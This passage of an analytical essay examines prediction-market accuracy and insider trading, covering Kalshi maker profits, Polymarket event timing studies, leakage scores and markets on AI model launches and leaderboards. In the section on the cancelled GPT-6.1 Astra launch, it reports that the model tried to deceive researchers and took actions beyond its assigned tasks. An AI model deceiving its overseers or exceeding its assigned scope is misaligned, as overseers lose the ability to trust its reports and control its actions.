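Wash trading is a different problem, in which a trader buys from an account that they or an associate control, making the market look busier than it is. A week before the election, Fortune reported that researchers suspected wash trading on Polymarket, and Polymarket replied that its terms prohibit manipulation. Simply adding up the flows in Polymarket's blockchain records also inflates trading figures, because it counts some trades twice.

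Wash trades have none of the benefits of other noise, because an engineer can't win money from someone trading with themselves. They can still mislead an outsider. When a quiet Polymarket contract has a bid of 0.30 and an ask of 0.45, the site shows the last traded price, so someone could sell one share to themselves at 0.44 and make that the displayed price.

### Who pays on Kalshi

Kalshi's trade records identify who posted the standing offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker), so researchers can see directly which side loses money to the other. Bartlett and O'Hara used 41.6 million of these trades to compare "single-name" markets, on a particular person or company, with "broad-based" ones on things like inflation or share indexes. A contract on OpenAI's next launch would resemble the single-name group, where a few people may know the answer.

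As Kyle's model predicts, a given amount of net buying moved prices more in single-name markets, and the moves were almost entirely permanent. Makers still earned more in these markets, at 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 cents in broad-based ones. This is surprising because makers charge too little to cover their losses if many takers are informed. If 20% of takers know the outcome of a contract priced at $0.50, makers who hold their positions to the end need to charge about 10 cents above or below the fair price to break even. They charge about 3 cents, which is enough to cover only 6% of takers being informed.

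The money came from people who bet too often that something would happen. In single-name markets, takers bought Yes 61% of the time, but about 33% of the contracts resolved Yes.

| Single-name markets | Makers' result when the answer was No | Makers' result when the answer was Yes |
|---|---|---|
| From takers who bought Yes | +$18.22 million | −$8.31 million |
| From takers who bought No | −$11.97 million | +$6.65 million |
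| Total | +$6.25 million | −$1.66 million |

When the answer was No, makers collected $1.52 from mistaken Yes buyers for every dollar they paid to people who had correctly bought No. Some of those winners were just lucky, so the table shows that makers could afford to lose money to informed traders, but not how much they lost to them. The calculation leaves out trading fees and assumes that makers kept every position until the market settled.

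In a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, uninformed traders covered the makers' losses to informed ones. According to the Wall Street Journal, members of a student fraternity learned from his stepson that he wasn't going, and bet accordingly. The Yes price fell from about $0.70 to $0.30 before the game as their information reached the market. Makers lost money to the fraternity but made more from people who kept buying Yes, and finished $29,274 ahead.

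The subsidy can also run out. In January 2026, Kalshi had a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings call. An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price jumped to about $0.90. Traders who had read the rules realised that this didn't count and bought large amounts of No. Makers lost $75,754 over the life of that market.

Noise traders keep market makers in business, but they also distort the price. The average single-name market traded 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which such contracts paid out. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. Broad-based markets were off by 0.2 points.

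Traders could in theory correct this bias by selling Yes in every market. That strategy would have earned $9.91 million, more than twice what makers earned from trading on both sides. But its profits varied more than three times as much from market to market as the makers' did, and the worst fifth of results all came from contracts that paid Yes. A trader who only sells Yes is exposed to every insider who knows the event will happen. The bias grew from late 2024 as Kalshi expanded, so more trading hasn't removed it.

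*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a related bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts traded up to April 2025. People who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who bought at above 50 cents earned a small profit. The average return was −9.6% for makers and −31.5% for takers.

Those losses can be consistent with the profits that Bartlett and O'Hara found, because the two studies average differently. Suppose a maker buys one share at $0.05 that pays nothing and another at $0.95 that pays $1. The maker has lost nothing overall, but the percentage returns are −100% and about +5%, which average about −47%. Averages of percentage returns give cheap contracts a lot of weight, and many of Kalshi's contracts are cheap.

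Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which people overestimate small chances only slightly. On average, traders in the model see an event with a true probability of 0.02 as having a probability of 0.06. An outsider should therefore probably read a price of 0.06 on a long shot, such as a proof of a particular conjecture by next month, as a smaller chance. A professional might not bother to correct the price, because makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average with a standard deviation of 33%, and most of these markets offer little money to win.

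### Direction, money and competition

Busier markets are not clearly more or less accurate than quieter ones. They should be more accurate if noise trading always paid for better information, and less accurate if it were simply harmful. Clinton and Huang found no link between trading volume and accuracy once they allowed for the type of market. Bürgi and colleagues found the strongest bias in the fifth of contracts with the least trading, but no steady improvement as trading increased further. These results are roughly what Kyle's model predicts when noise is random and informed traders can match it. Changing those assumptions in the scoring example shows when noise does harm.

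Suppose noise traders are fans who buy 600 more contracts than they sell on average. If market makers know this, they subtract 600 from the total order and the price is as accurate as before. If nobody knows, the price is 600 × $0.005 = $3 too high on average. If only the insider notices, she buys 300 fewer contracts and halves the error. Kalshi's makers have had plenty of time to notice that takers favour Yes, but in an order book they can't subtract the excess. They have to sell to those takers and risk trading with an insider.

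The insider's budget matters just as much. If the noise doubles but she can't afford to double her order, the price removes only a fifth of the variance instead of half. PredictIt's $850 limit made this more likely, and it could happen on Polymarket too if the only person who knows a launch date has a few hundred dollars to spend and thousands of fans are betting.

Competition among insiders has the opposite effect. If *N* insiders know the true score and trade separately, the same calculation shows that the price removes *N*/(*N* + 1) of the variance. Two insiders remove two-thirds of it and four remove 80%, because each buys without considering how that worsens the price for the others. Noise is therefore least harmful when many people share the same secret and can afford to bet on it. Many people often know a launch date in advance, but usually not a leaderboard result, because each lab's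 staff know only about their own model.

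## Do informed traders act early or late?

Competition among insiders also affects how soon they trade. Optimists expect informed people to trade quickly, because somebody else may use the same information first. Groeger expects them to wait. The late surge in trading before the Iowa caucus fits that view, although the news that evening also explains it.

### Racing, waiting and bluffing

In Kyle's model, an engineer who alone knows a launch date spreads her orders over many rounds to avoid pushing up the price. If a second engineer knows the date too, each has reason to trade early, before the other does. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that such insiders compete so hard that the price very quickly reflects most of their shared information. As the time between rounds approaches zero, the price reflects all of it immediately.

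In *Risk aversion, imperfect competition, and long-lived information*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1994) used a later version of Kyle's model to show that even a lone insider may trade early if she dislikes risk. An employee betting a month's salary is probably more like this insider than like the trader in Kyle's original model.

Traders who know different things have another problem, because each trade reveals information to the others. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) showed that whether traders facing an automated market maker would bet honestly at the first opportunity depends on how their information is related.

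Suppose a company has already decided whether to launch next week, and the public thinks either choice is equally likely. Two employees have each overheard a separate rumour that is right 80% of the time. If the market maker pays for reducing the squared error, as in Carol's case, the first to trade expects to earn 9 cents and the second only about 4, because the second rumour usually repeats the first, so both have reason to trade early. Chen and colleagues used a logarithmic payment rule instead, and proved that when traders' clues are related only through the outcome, immediate honest betting is the only equilibrium.

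Alice and Bob have the opposite incentive, because their launch needs both the tests that Alice knows about and the servers that Bob knows about. Before either learns anything, the first to trade can expect to earn 6.25 cents and the second 12.5 cents. If one trades first, the other learns from the price what the first trader knew and makes the larger correction, so each would rather wait.

Alice might also bluff, as Carol could, by selling first to make Bob think the tests had failed. For independent clues that jointly determine an outcome, Chen and colleagues proved that immediate honest betting is not an equilibrium if anyone can trade more than once. Without a fixed last round, no equilibrium reveals everything in a finite number of trades. The proof assumes that every clue always matters, which isn't quite true here because Bob's servers are irrelevant if the tests failed, but the reason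 to wait is the same.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended these results. Clues are substitutes if each is worth less to somebody who already has the others, and complements if each is worth more. With a strong enough form of substitutes, traders in every equilibrium trade as early as they can, while with equally strong complements they wait as long as they can. They also concluded that a designer cannot always find a payment rule that turns a given set of clues into substitutes.

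Rumours about a single launch date are probably substitutes, so several employees who hear them should race to trade first. The scores of two labs' unreleased models are closer to complements. If a Google engineer bets early on a leaderboard contract, the bet helps an OpenAI engineer make the final correction to the price, so the Google engineer may do better by waiting.

These models assume that traders know who might hold which clue. An engineer on Polymarket doesn't know whether her colleagues are betting, or whether a journalist will publish the date tomorrow. That uncertainty should make her less willing to wait. Chen and colleagues found that if a market maker shrinks the gains and losses on later trades, the price approaches its fully informed value exponentially fast, even when traders have a reason to bluff. Fear of a leak might have a similar effect without any change to the rules.

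### The cost of being early

Because trades on Polymarket are public, an insider who starts buying three weeks ahead gives other people three weeks to copy her. Copying hurts her if she still wants to buy, but helps her if she has already spent her money and hopes to sell at a higher price. Either way, copying helps outsiders when she is right, because it moves the price further than her own budget could.

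Some suspected insiders have waited until almost the last moment. In February 2026, six new Polymarket accounts bought Yes shares for as little as 10 cents in the hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They made about $1.2 million, according to *ForesightFlow* (Nechepurenko, 2026).

An early trade also ties up money. Suppose a contract on an unlikely milestone has three years left, the true chance is 2%, and a No share costs $0.95. The share pays $0.98 on average, a return of about 3% over three years, or 1% a year. An analyst who can earn 4% a year in a savings account has no reason to buy it, so the price of a Yes share can stay at $0.05 even if she knows it is worth only $0.02.

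She would pay at most 0.98/1.04³ = $0.87 for a No share, so she wouldn't bet against Yes until its price reached $0.13. She would buy Yes only if it fell below 0.02/1.04³, just under $0.02. Between those prices she stays out of the market, and people who think less carefully about interest set the price. If the platform paid her 4% on the money in her position, the gap would disappear.

An engineer who knows that a launch is coming next month and can buy Yes at $0.25 will quadruple her money, so the interest she forgoes hardly matters. Forgone interest mainly deters people with a small advantage on a contract that resolves far in the future.

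Prices do seem to be less reliable far from the deadline. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 292 million trades in 327,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts up to the end of 2025. The study compares each price with how often such contracts paid out, after converting both to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of Yes divided by the chance of No):

log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the price.

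Prices match frequencies if *a* is zero and the slope *b* is 1, and they are too close to 50% if *b* is above 1. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 when more than a month remained. With a slope of 1.32, a price of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 0.75, and a price of 0.05 corresponds to about 0.02, the same gap as in the three-year example.

Tied-up money can explain only part of this. Someone who pays $0.70 for a share worth $0.75 expects a 7% return, far more than a savings account pays in three months. Le suggests that in politics, confident bettors on opposite sides cancel each other out and hold prices near the middle.

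The slope also varies widely by subject. More than a month ahead, it was 1.74 for sport and 1.73 for politics but 0.96 for entertainment. Le has no category for AI and left out Polymarket contracts on technology launches, so applying the 1.32 correction to a contract on next year's models would be rash.

The slope also doesn't show when informed people trade, since a market can be well calibrated without them. A slope above 1 means prices already lean in the right direction, but not far enough.

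### How early prices moved before 208 events

*Whether Is Not When* tests timing more directly, using all 1.24 billion Polymarket trades up to late September 2026. The researchers selected 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, such as military strikes, ceasefires and meetings between leaders. They dated each event by the first online report that met the contract's rules. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks, which announce their meeting dates in advance.

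For each event, the study followed the most heavily traded contract that paid Yes, and counted the event as predicted if the price was at least 0.5 beforehand. Recall is the share of events that happened that were predicted in this sense. One day ahead, recall was 56% for geopolitical events (109 of the 193 with a contract then trading) and 100% for the 51 central-bank decisions. A week ahead, it was 43% and 98%. For the geopolitical events, recall reached 64% six hours before the first report and 78% one minute before.

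Polymarket itself reported in March 2025 that its prices were on the correct side of 0.5 a month before resolution in 90.4% of markets. This figure is flattering because 74% of its settled Yes/No markets resolved No, so pricing every event at 0.01 would have been "correct" 74% of the time.

Recall can be low even when traders price events correctly. If ten events each have a 30% chance and the market prices them all at 0.30, about three will happen and recall will be zero. The comparison with central banks is also weak evidence about insiders, because officials often hint at their decisions and anyone can read the same forecasts. The figures are most useful for showing what an outsider can expect to see before each kind of event.

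Some unscheduled events were much easier to predict than others. The median price one day ahead was 0.97 for talks, meetings and calls, and 0.76 for sanctions and diplomatic measures, but only 0.32 for strikes and ceasefires. Diplomats often announce meetings in advance, while generals try to keep attacks secret. After controlling for the type of event, the deadline and other differences, the researchers found no sign that contracts with more trading gave earlier warning. This does not support the theory that having many noise traders draws informed traders in sooner.

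Some of the rise in the last few hours probably comes from errors in dating the first reports. An AI agent searched for the first report of each event and may have missed earlier ones. In 157 of 353 contracts, the price had settled close to $1 before the report the agent found, by a median of three hours. Those traders may have had private information, or they may have read an earlier post. Among the 126 events for which separate searches agreed to within six minutes, recall rose from 67% six hours ahead to 75% one minute ahead, a rise of eight points instead of fourteen.

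### Knowing whether and knowing when

A low price can mean that traders doubt an event will happen, or that they expect it after the deadline. A deadline ladder separates the two. On 21 February 2026, a week before the attack on Iran, Polymarket had these prices for a US strike by each date:

| Deadline | Price |
|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.20 |
| 31 March | 0.63 |
| 31 December | 0.75 |

The December contract also covered a strike in February, so its price of 0.75 was the implied chance of a strike at any time in the rest of the year. If a strike came, the implied chance that it would come by the end of February was 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27. Someone who saw only the February contract would have thought that traders considered a strike unlikely, when they considered it likely but not imminent. Of the 18 contracts trading that day that eventually paid Yes, only eight were priced above 0.5.

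The researchers split each forecast's score in the same way. They used the log score, the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, for which zero is perfect. If the three contracts above were the whole ladder, the score would be

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27, or about −2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9.

Most of the penalty came from the date, although the prices did contain some information about it. A forecaster who gave a strike a 75% chance by December, and thought it equally likely on each remaining day, would have given it only a 3% chance by 28 February. The researchers used this kind of forecast as their benchmark for timing. Their benchmark for whether an event would happen was how often events on ladders of similar length had happened.

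Across 12,573 daily readings of 282 ladders, prices beat the benchmark by an average of 0.25 bits in predicting whether a milestone would be reached and 0.04 bits in predicting when. Timing therefore accounted for about one eighth of the total gain. A gain of 0.25 bits means giving the actual outcome a probability about 19% higher than the benchmark did, and a gain of 0.04 bits means about 3% higher.

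The timing figure is so low partly because it counts as zero whenever the event never happened, which was the case for two-thirds of the readings. When the event did happen, the gain on timing was 0.11 bits, or about 8%. Nearly all of that gain came from days when prices already implied at least an even chance of the event.

The dates implied by prices were often far off. The researchers took the first deadline priced at 0.5 or more as the date implied by the market. Of the 50 events with a suitable ladder of deadlines one day before the event, 42 had a deadline priced that high, and it fell a median of 18 days after the event. The other eight had none.

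Traders also raised false alarms. The contract on a strike on Iran by 31 January reached 0.78 in mid-January and then paid nothing. The February contract fell from about 0.60 at the end of January to 0.07 the day before the attack, so an outsider watching the price would have thought a strike was becoming less likely.

People still bet heavily on dates. Gains and losses from timing came to $836 million, compared with $662 million from betting on whether events would happen. *Whether Is Not When* estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of accounts that had bet on timing in at least five ladders were truly skilled at it. The top 1% of winning accounts made 80% of the timing profits.

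Yet these accounts' purchases over the previous day did not help predict whether an event would happen within three days, once the researchers controlled for current prices. The traders behind them may still have known something, because the price already reflects any purchase that moved it. But the result suggests that an outsider who tracks successful accounts will learn little about an event's timing beyond what can be inferred from the price.

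Reading the whole ladder helps somewhat. The researchers used all the deadlines together to estimate the chance of an event within seven days, and compared that estimate with the price of the first contract that covered those seven days. If a reader treats 0.5 or more as a warning, 45% of the ladder's warnings were right, compared with 24% of the single contract's, but the ladder caught only 19% of events, compared with 44% for the single contract.

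The estimate of one eighth is imprecise. The ladders come from only 45 separate storylines, such as the confrontation between the United States and Iran, and the uncertainty range for the timing gain includes zero. For 76 of the 208 events, the main contract opened less than a week before the event, so it could not have given a week's warning.

### Scoring how much leaked early

The Information Leakage Score, which Nechepurenko introduced, measures how much of a price's total movement happened before the news:

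score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final payout − opening price).

Suppose a contract on a model launch opens at 0.20, stands at 0.60 just before the announcement and then pays $1. The score is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5, so half the move came before the announcement. A score of zero means the price just before the announcement was no closer to the outcome than at the open, and a negative score means it had moved away from the outcome. The score does not measure lead time, since a rise ten minutes before the news counts as much as one three weeks before. Trading by an insider can also produce the same score as trading by an analyst who has read public hints carefully.

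Nechepurenko treats the score as meaningful only if the opening price is between 0.10 and 0.90, the total move is at least five cents, and the result does not change much when the assumed time of the news shifts.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to apply the score to 18 contracts on the Iran conflict and could calculate it for only one. That contract asked whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. Its price opened at 0.25 and was 0.335 a minute before the recorded time of a special-forces operation on 3 April, so the score was 0.085/0.75 = 0.11.

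Traders then decided that the operation didn't count, and the price fell almost to zero before the contract resolved Yes on 9 April. If the calculation uses the price one hour before resolution instead, the score is −0.33. A researcher who got the time of the news wrong would have concluded that the market had moved away from the truth.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* applied the method to Polymarket contracts on military action, regulation and company announcements, but few of the contracts passed the filters.

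| Requirement | Markets left |
|---|---|
| Relevant subject and at least $50,000 traded | 12,708 |
| Resolution rule that points to a clear event or deadline | 2,375 |
| Not a deadline contract that paid No | 1,151 |
| Date of the event found with enough confidence | 442 |
| Complete price history | 358 |
| Valid score | 88 |
| Score that stays stable when the time shifts | 12 |

Ambiguous wording removed the most contracts. If a contract pays on a "strike" or on someone being in "custody", there may be no single moment when the news broke. Wording also ruled out 14 of 32 contracts connected to publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading. Only one of the 32, a contract on US approval of Bitcoin funds, produced a valid score, which was 0.012. When Nechepurenko checked the news dates for a sample of 50 markets with a second search, the two searches agreed on the exact day only 58%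 of the time.

The median score was negative in every group of markets, but much of that may be because the fair price falls as the deadline approaches without the event happening. Suppose an event is equally likely on each remaining day, and a 30-day contract opens at 0.50. If the event hasn't happened after 20 days, the fair price is only 0.21. If it then happens, the score is −0.59, even though traders priced the contract correctly.

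Correcting for this effect raised the median for formal regulatory decisions since late 2024 from −0.21 to about zero, but the median for regulatory announcements with scheduled dates stayed near −0.8. The latter group contains at most 19 markets, but its result suggests that prices may not anticipate every scheduled event as well as they anticipated the central banks.

### Which AI events resemble which

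*Whether Is Not When* covers only geopolitics, so applying its findings to AI requires inference. The AI contracts most like those on central-bank decisions have a fixed date and mostly public evidence. For example, everyone can see who leads Chatbot Arena in the days before a contract resolves, and only a last-minute release or a close race is likely to change the ranking. Contracts on launches that a company has already scheduled publicly are similar.

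Unannounced launches are harder to classify. A company may guard the date as closely as a government guards a planned strike, but many people may know it and have a reason to trade before the others do, and companies often drop hints. Launches might therefore be more like talks between governments, where the median price a day ahead was 0.97, than like strikes, where it was 0.32. The accounts that bet on GPT-5.2 did so over a week, which is at least longer than the few hours before the attack on Iran.

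A proof of a famous conjecture looks more like a true surprise. Very few people may know about it, and they may be unsure whether it is correct until someone checks it. On Kalshi's Millennium Prize contract, they would also have to wait for an official award, so their money could be tied up long after the proof was public.

An announcement by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI would probably also be a surprise, since the company can choose the day. If the geopolitical pattern holds, a deadline ladder on that announcement could show that traders think it likely within a few years, but the prices might not help predict the month until much later.

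## Markets on model releases and leaderboards

The evidence from AI markets consists mostly of news reports about suspicious bets and scattered price records. It is thinner than the research on geopolitical events, but it directly concerns private information about AI, and in one case an AI company has confirmed that an employee traded on such information.

### Suspected insider bets

In February 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on Polymarket and other prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reprints much of the story. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told staff about the dismissal earlier that year. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't check how early the trades were made or whether they moved a price.

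Wired also reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, examined bets on OpenAI made since March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (blockchain accounts) as suspected insider trades. The criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. The flagged positions were bets on when OpenAI would release products such as GPT-5, the video generator Sora and its web browser, and on whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

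Card Player reports that Haeju Jeong, an engineer at Meta, accused an account called AlphaRacoon of trading on inside knowledge. Jeong wrote on X that the account had made over $150,000 by predicting the early release of Google's Gemini 3.0 and had later won 22 of 23 bets on Google's search rankings. Prosecutors have since charged a Google engineer over search-ranking bets. The GPT-5.2 bets that Drew reported were much smaller.

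| Event | Accounts | Reported money | Time before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return to OpenAI, November 2023 | 1 | Over $16,000 profit | Two to three days |
| OpenAI's browser, October 2025 | 13 | $309,486 staked | Up to 40 hours |
| Gemini 3.0, November 2025 | 1 | Over $150,000 profit | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 4 | Over $13,000 profit | Up to a week |

None of these cases proves insider trading. The Altman bet is the easiest to explain innocently, because newspapers were already reporting talks about his return when the bettor bought shares through a new wallet. The browser bets look more suspicious because they came from 13 new wallets and all backed the right outcome. But one person can open 13 wallets, and the number means little without knowing how many large bets on the wrong dates also came from new wallets. Many people do get dates wrong. Polymarket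 Explorer's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model by December 9* lists 1,184 traders in a contract whose deadline passed two days before GPT-5.2 came out.

Mitts and Ofir screened Polymarket more broadly for large, well-timed and profitable bets, according to Nechepurenko's summary. Of the trades they flagged, 69.9% won, far more than chance would produce. About 30% lost even though the screen took profit into account, which gives some idea of the error rate.

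The short lead times may partly reflect how people look for insiders. A new account that makes one large bet just before a launch is easy to spot. An employee who has used the same account for years and buys a few shares a week for two months would probably escape notice.

### Prices before the browser launch

OpenAI launched the browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025. Reuters had reported in July that the company was preparing one, so the launch date was the main thing still secret. According to Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025?*, an archived record of Polymarket's contract on a launch that year, a Yes share cost about $0.49 on 22 September. It cost $0.71 about a day before the contract settled and $0.9995 an hour before. The last price is not evidence of a leak, because the contract settled on launch day and OpenAI had posted a public teaser that morning.

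Other platforms gave different probabilities. Kalshi's contract traded above 0.80 for most of October and finally rose to 0.99 when the teaser appeared, according to Kalshi's *OpenAI finally unveils AI powered Atlas web browser*. A thinly traded play-money contract, *OpenAI launches browser in 2025?*, was at 0.58 three days before the launch.

All of these prices favoured a launch in 2025, but the year still had ten weeks left. An outsider who saw $0.71 on 20 October had no reason to expect the browser to launch the next day.

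Someone who knew the date could have made a 41% return on that share. A contract with an October deadline should have been cheaper and therefore more profitable, so an outsider would need to look for insiders there. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says the 13 wallets bet on the launch date, which is consistent with this.

Whether $309,486 was enough to notice depends on which contracts the wallets bought. The contract with a 24 October deadline had 206 traders and $365,000 in volume, according to Polymarket Explorer's *OpenAI browser by October 24*. If all the money had gone there, it would have made up about 85% of the trading and probably moved the price a long way. In the 31 October contract, which had $5.5 million in volume, it would have been less than 6%. The reports do not include the prices these wallets paid, so we can't tell how much warning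 the trades gave.

An outsider might have noticed the wallets themselves. David Szakonyi, co-founder of the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, has cautioned that unusual bets on Polymarket are highly visible and often copied by large traders and bots, according to inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). Szakonyi was discussing military markets, but trades in AI contracts are just as public. Copying makes suspicious clusters harder to interpret, since one informed trader and 12 imitators can look like 13 insiders.

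The suspicious GPT-5.2 bets were too small to have had much effect on the price. If Yes shares cost $0.50, the four accounts would have needed to stake only $13,000 in total to make $13,000 in profit. Polyguana records $9.2 million in trading on which day OpenAI would next release a frontier model. Even if the accounts knew the date for certain, their bets might not have moved the price enough for outsiders to distinguish the change from everyday trading.

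Prices can also rise before a launch because of public leaks. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reported that Polymarket's contract on a GPT-5.5 release by 23 April had climbed from 0.64 to 0.93 in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The model was released on 23 April, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release Sets New Market Expectations* (Miller, 2026) reported that the price rose from 0.87 to 0.996 over the last 24 hours. A price of 0.64 a week ahead is a useful warning, whoever made the trades. But anyone who had seen the Codex leak already had much of the information behind the later rise.

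### The date and name of GPT-6 Astra

The best record of prices before an AI launch is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced on 3 September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed the model on 1 August under the name Astra, without a release date. Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) had these prices on 14 August:

| Deadline | Price | Implied chance of release since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
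| 31 August | 0.13 | – |
| 15 September | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 30 September | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 31 October | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Traders correctly expected a launch in September, but they thought it more likely in the second half of the month than the first. The earliest deadline priced at 0.5 or more was 30 September, almost four weeks after the announcement. As with the attack on Iran, prices were a better guide to whether the event would happen than to when.

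Most of the later rise followed public news. On 1 September, OpenAI posted that it planned to make Astra available soon. On Kalshi, the highest bid for a Yes share on a release before 18 September rose from 73 cents the night before the post to 82 cents that evening and 93 cents the next morning (Hari, 2026, *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*). By that afternoon, a Polymarket contract on a release by 3 September was at 0.855, so traders expected the release by the next day.

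Even that contract was risky for an insider to buy. Willison (2026) notes in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised ordinary subscribers access over the following days. Polymarket's August ladder required availability to the general public. If the 3 September contract had the same rule, someone who knew the announcement date could still have lost money.

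The model's name was a better-kept secret. Kalshi had one set of contracts on the release of Astra under any name and another on the release of "a model called GPT-6 or greater". Nearly every outcome that paid on the second would also pay on the first, so dividing the second price by the first gives the implied chance that Astra would be called GPT-6. On the afternoon of 2 September, the contracts with a 1 October deadline implied a chance of 0.88/0.985, or about 89%.

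Earlier that day, the GPT-6 contract had reached 61 cents at 4 a.m. Eastern time, then fallen as low as 17 cents by 11 a.m., while prices for an Astra release stayed high. Traders seemed fairly sure that OpenAI would not call the model GPT-6. Shortly before 12:30 p.m., the contract jumped to between 83 and 85 cents. Hari found no statement from OpenAI that could explain the jump. In late July, The Information had reported that the company was undecided about the name, and OpenAI's posts had only called the model Astra.

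Hari also gave six AI models the public record, but not the prices. Their median estimate was a 39% chance that the model would be called GPT-6. Hari preferred this kind of estimate to a price that had moved so much without any news. The next day, OpenAI named the model GPT-6 Astra.

This is the clearest sign in these cases that private information may have affected a price. Press officers, launch partners and journalists with advance briefings would have had reason to know the name by then. But Hari may have missed a public leak, and one result isn't enough to show which forecast was better, since the market's probability for the outcome (89%) was only about 2.3 times the AI models' (39%).

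Traders appeared to respond to each other. In the hour after noon, 22,795 contracts changed hands in the October market, while open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) fell from about 86,000 to about 80,000. Open interest falls when people who hold No shares buy Yes shares to close their positions. Many of the morning's sceptics evidently did this, unlike most of the PredictIt traders in Groeger's study. They may have changed their minds about the name or just wanted to limit their losses.

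The lead time was less than a day, and the market had been badly wrong an hour and a half earlier. An outsider who checked it at 11 a.m. would have been more confident in the wrong answer than someone who had only read OpenAI's posts.

### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

A cancelled launch is a useful test because private information should lower the price of a release rather than raise it. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, writes that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, adds that it had tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. If staff who knew about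 these problems were trading, the price of an October release should have fallen before the report.

Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?* (2026) opened on 4 September, with early prices of 0.29 for a release by 31 October and 0.74 for one by 31 December. Those prices were practically meaningless because, by the next day, traders had exchanged only one dollar on the December deadline and nothing on the October one.

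Nobody appears to have published the contract's prices between then and the Journal's report, so this test has no result yet. Polymarket's trade records would show how the price moved, but a fall alone would not be evidence of private information, because the fair price drops anyway as a deadline approaches. If a release was equally likely on each remaining day, a fair price of 0.29 would have fallen to about 0.18 by 28 September. Only a fall well below that, or a sudden one, would suggest that someone knew about the tests.

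The case also shows that an insider can know a company's plans and still lose money. An employee who heard in early September that OpenAI was aiming for October would have had good reason to buy Yes at $0.29, but the shares would have become worthless. The people running the safety tests had better information than those preparing the launch, and the executives who would decide whether the results were bad enough to cancel the launch had even better information.

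The choice of contract also mattered. Any Astra model numbered 6.1 or higher would count, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Someone who had bet against both deadlines because of the failed tests would have been right about October but wrong about December.

A delay may not lower prices much if traders expect it to be short. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of Astra's training after a security incident. Polymarket's price for an Astra release by 31 October was 89% on 14 August and 91% on 23 August. The model was released less than two weeks later.

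### Which company will lead the leaderboard

Much more money has gone into contracts on which company will have the "best" AI model at the end of each month, as ranked by the text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026. Monthly trading there peaked at $36 million in December 2025 and had fallen to $4 million by October 2026. Kalshi's volume over the same 15 months was about $12 million, counting each contract at its $1 face value.

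These markets' forecasts are less impressive than their trading volume suggests, because the leader seldom changes. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won from February to September, and Google won again in October. Always predicting that the previous month's winner would win again would have been right in 12 of the 14 months from September 2025 to October 2026.

Prices late in the month can therefore look accurate without containing any private information. Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026?* lists Anthropic at $0.88 and Google at one cent for the end of April 2026, five days before Anthropic won. But Anthropic had also won the previous two months. February and October 2026 are the months that could show whether traders foresaw a change. No published study appears to trace when Anthropic and Google became the favourites in those months,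 or whether they did so before the models responsible were released.

Most of what traders need is on the leaderboard itself. On 24 November 2026, Google had the top three models: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,539 points, Argon with 1,528 and Neon with 1,523. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. If one model leads another by *d* points, the expected share of comparisons it wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

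Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon means voters should prefer Carbon only about 51.6% of the time. A new model can therefore take first place by being slightly more popular, so a surprise launch is the main risk to the favourite. Google's price was 0.9725 that day, and Anthropic's was 0.0145. An Anthropic employee who knew that a stronger model would appear on the leaderboard before the end of the month could have multiplied their money by almost 70.

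Companies sometimes enter unreleased models in Arena under code names. Visitors can compare these models' answers with those of known models and guess which company made them. A trader who does this carefully may learn that a strong model is coming without knowing anybody at the company. The trader still doesn't know when the company will release it, and an unreleased model may not appear in the public ranking that settles the contract.

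The settlement rules affect how useful these clues are. Both exchanges use the ranking without "style control", Arena's statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. A model that wins votes with long, neatly formatted answers will do better in this ranking than in the adjusted one. Traders who check the wrong table may back the wrong company, and those who have read the rules can profit from that mistake.

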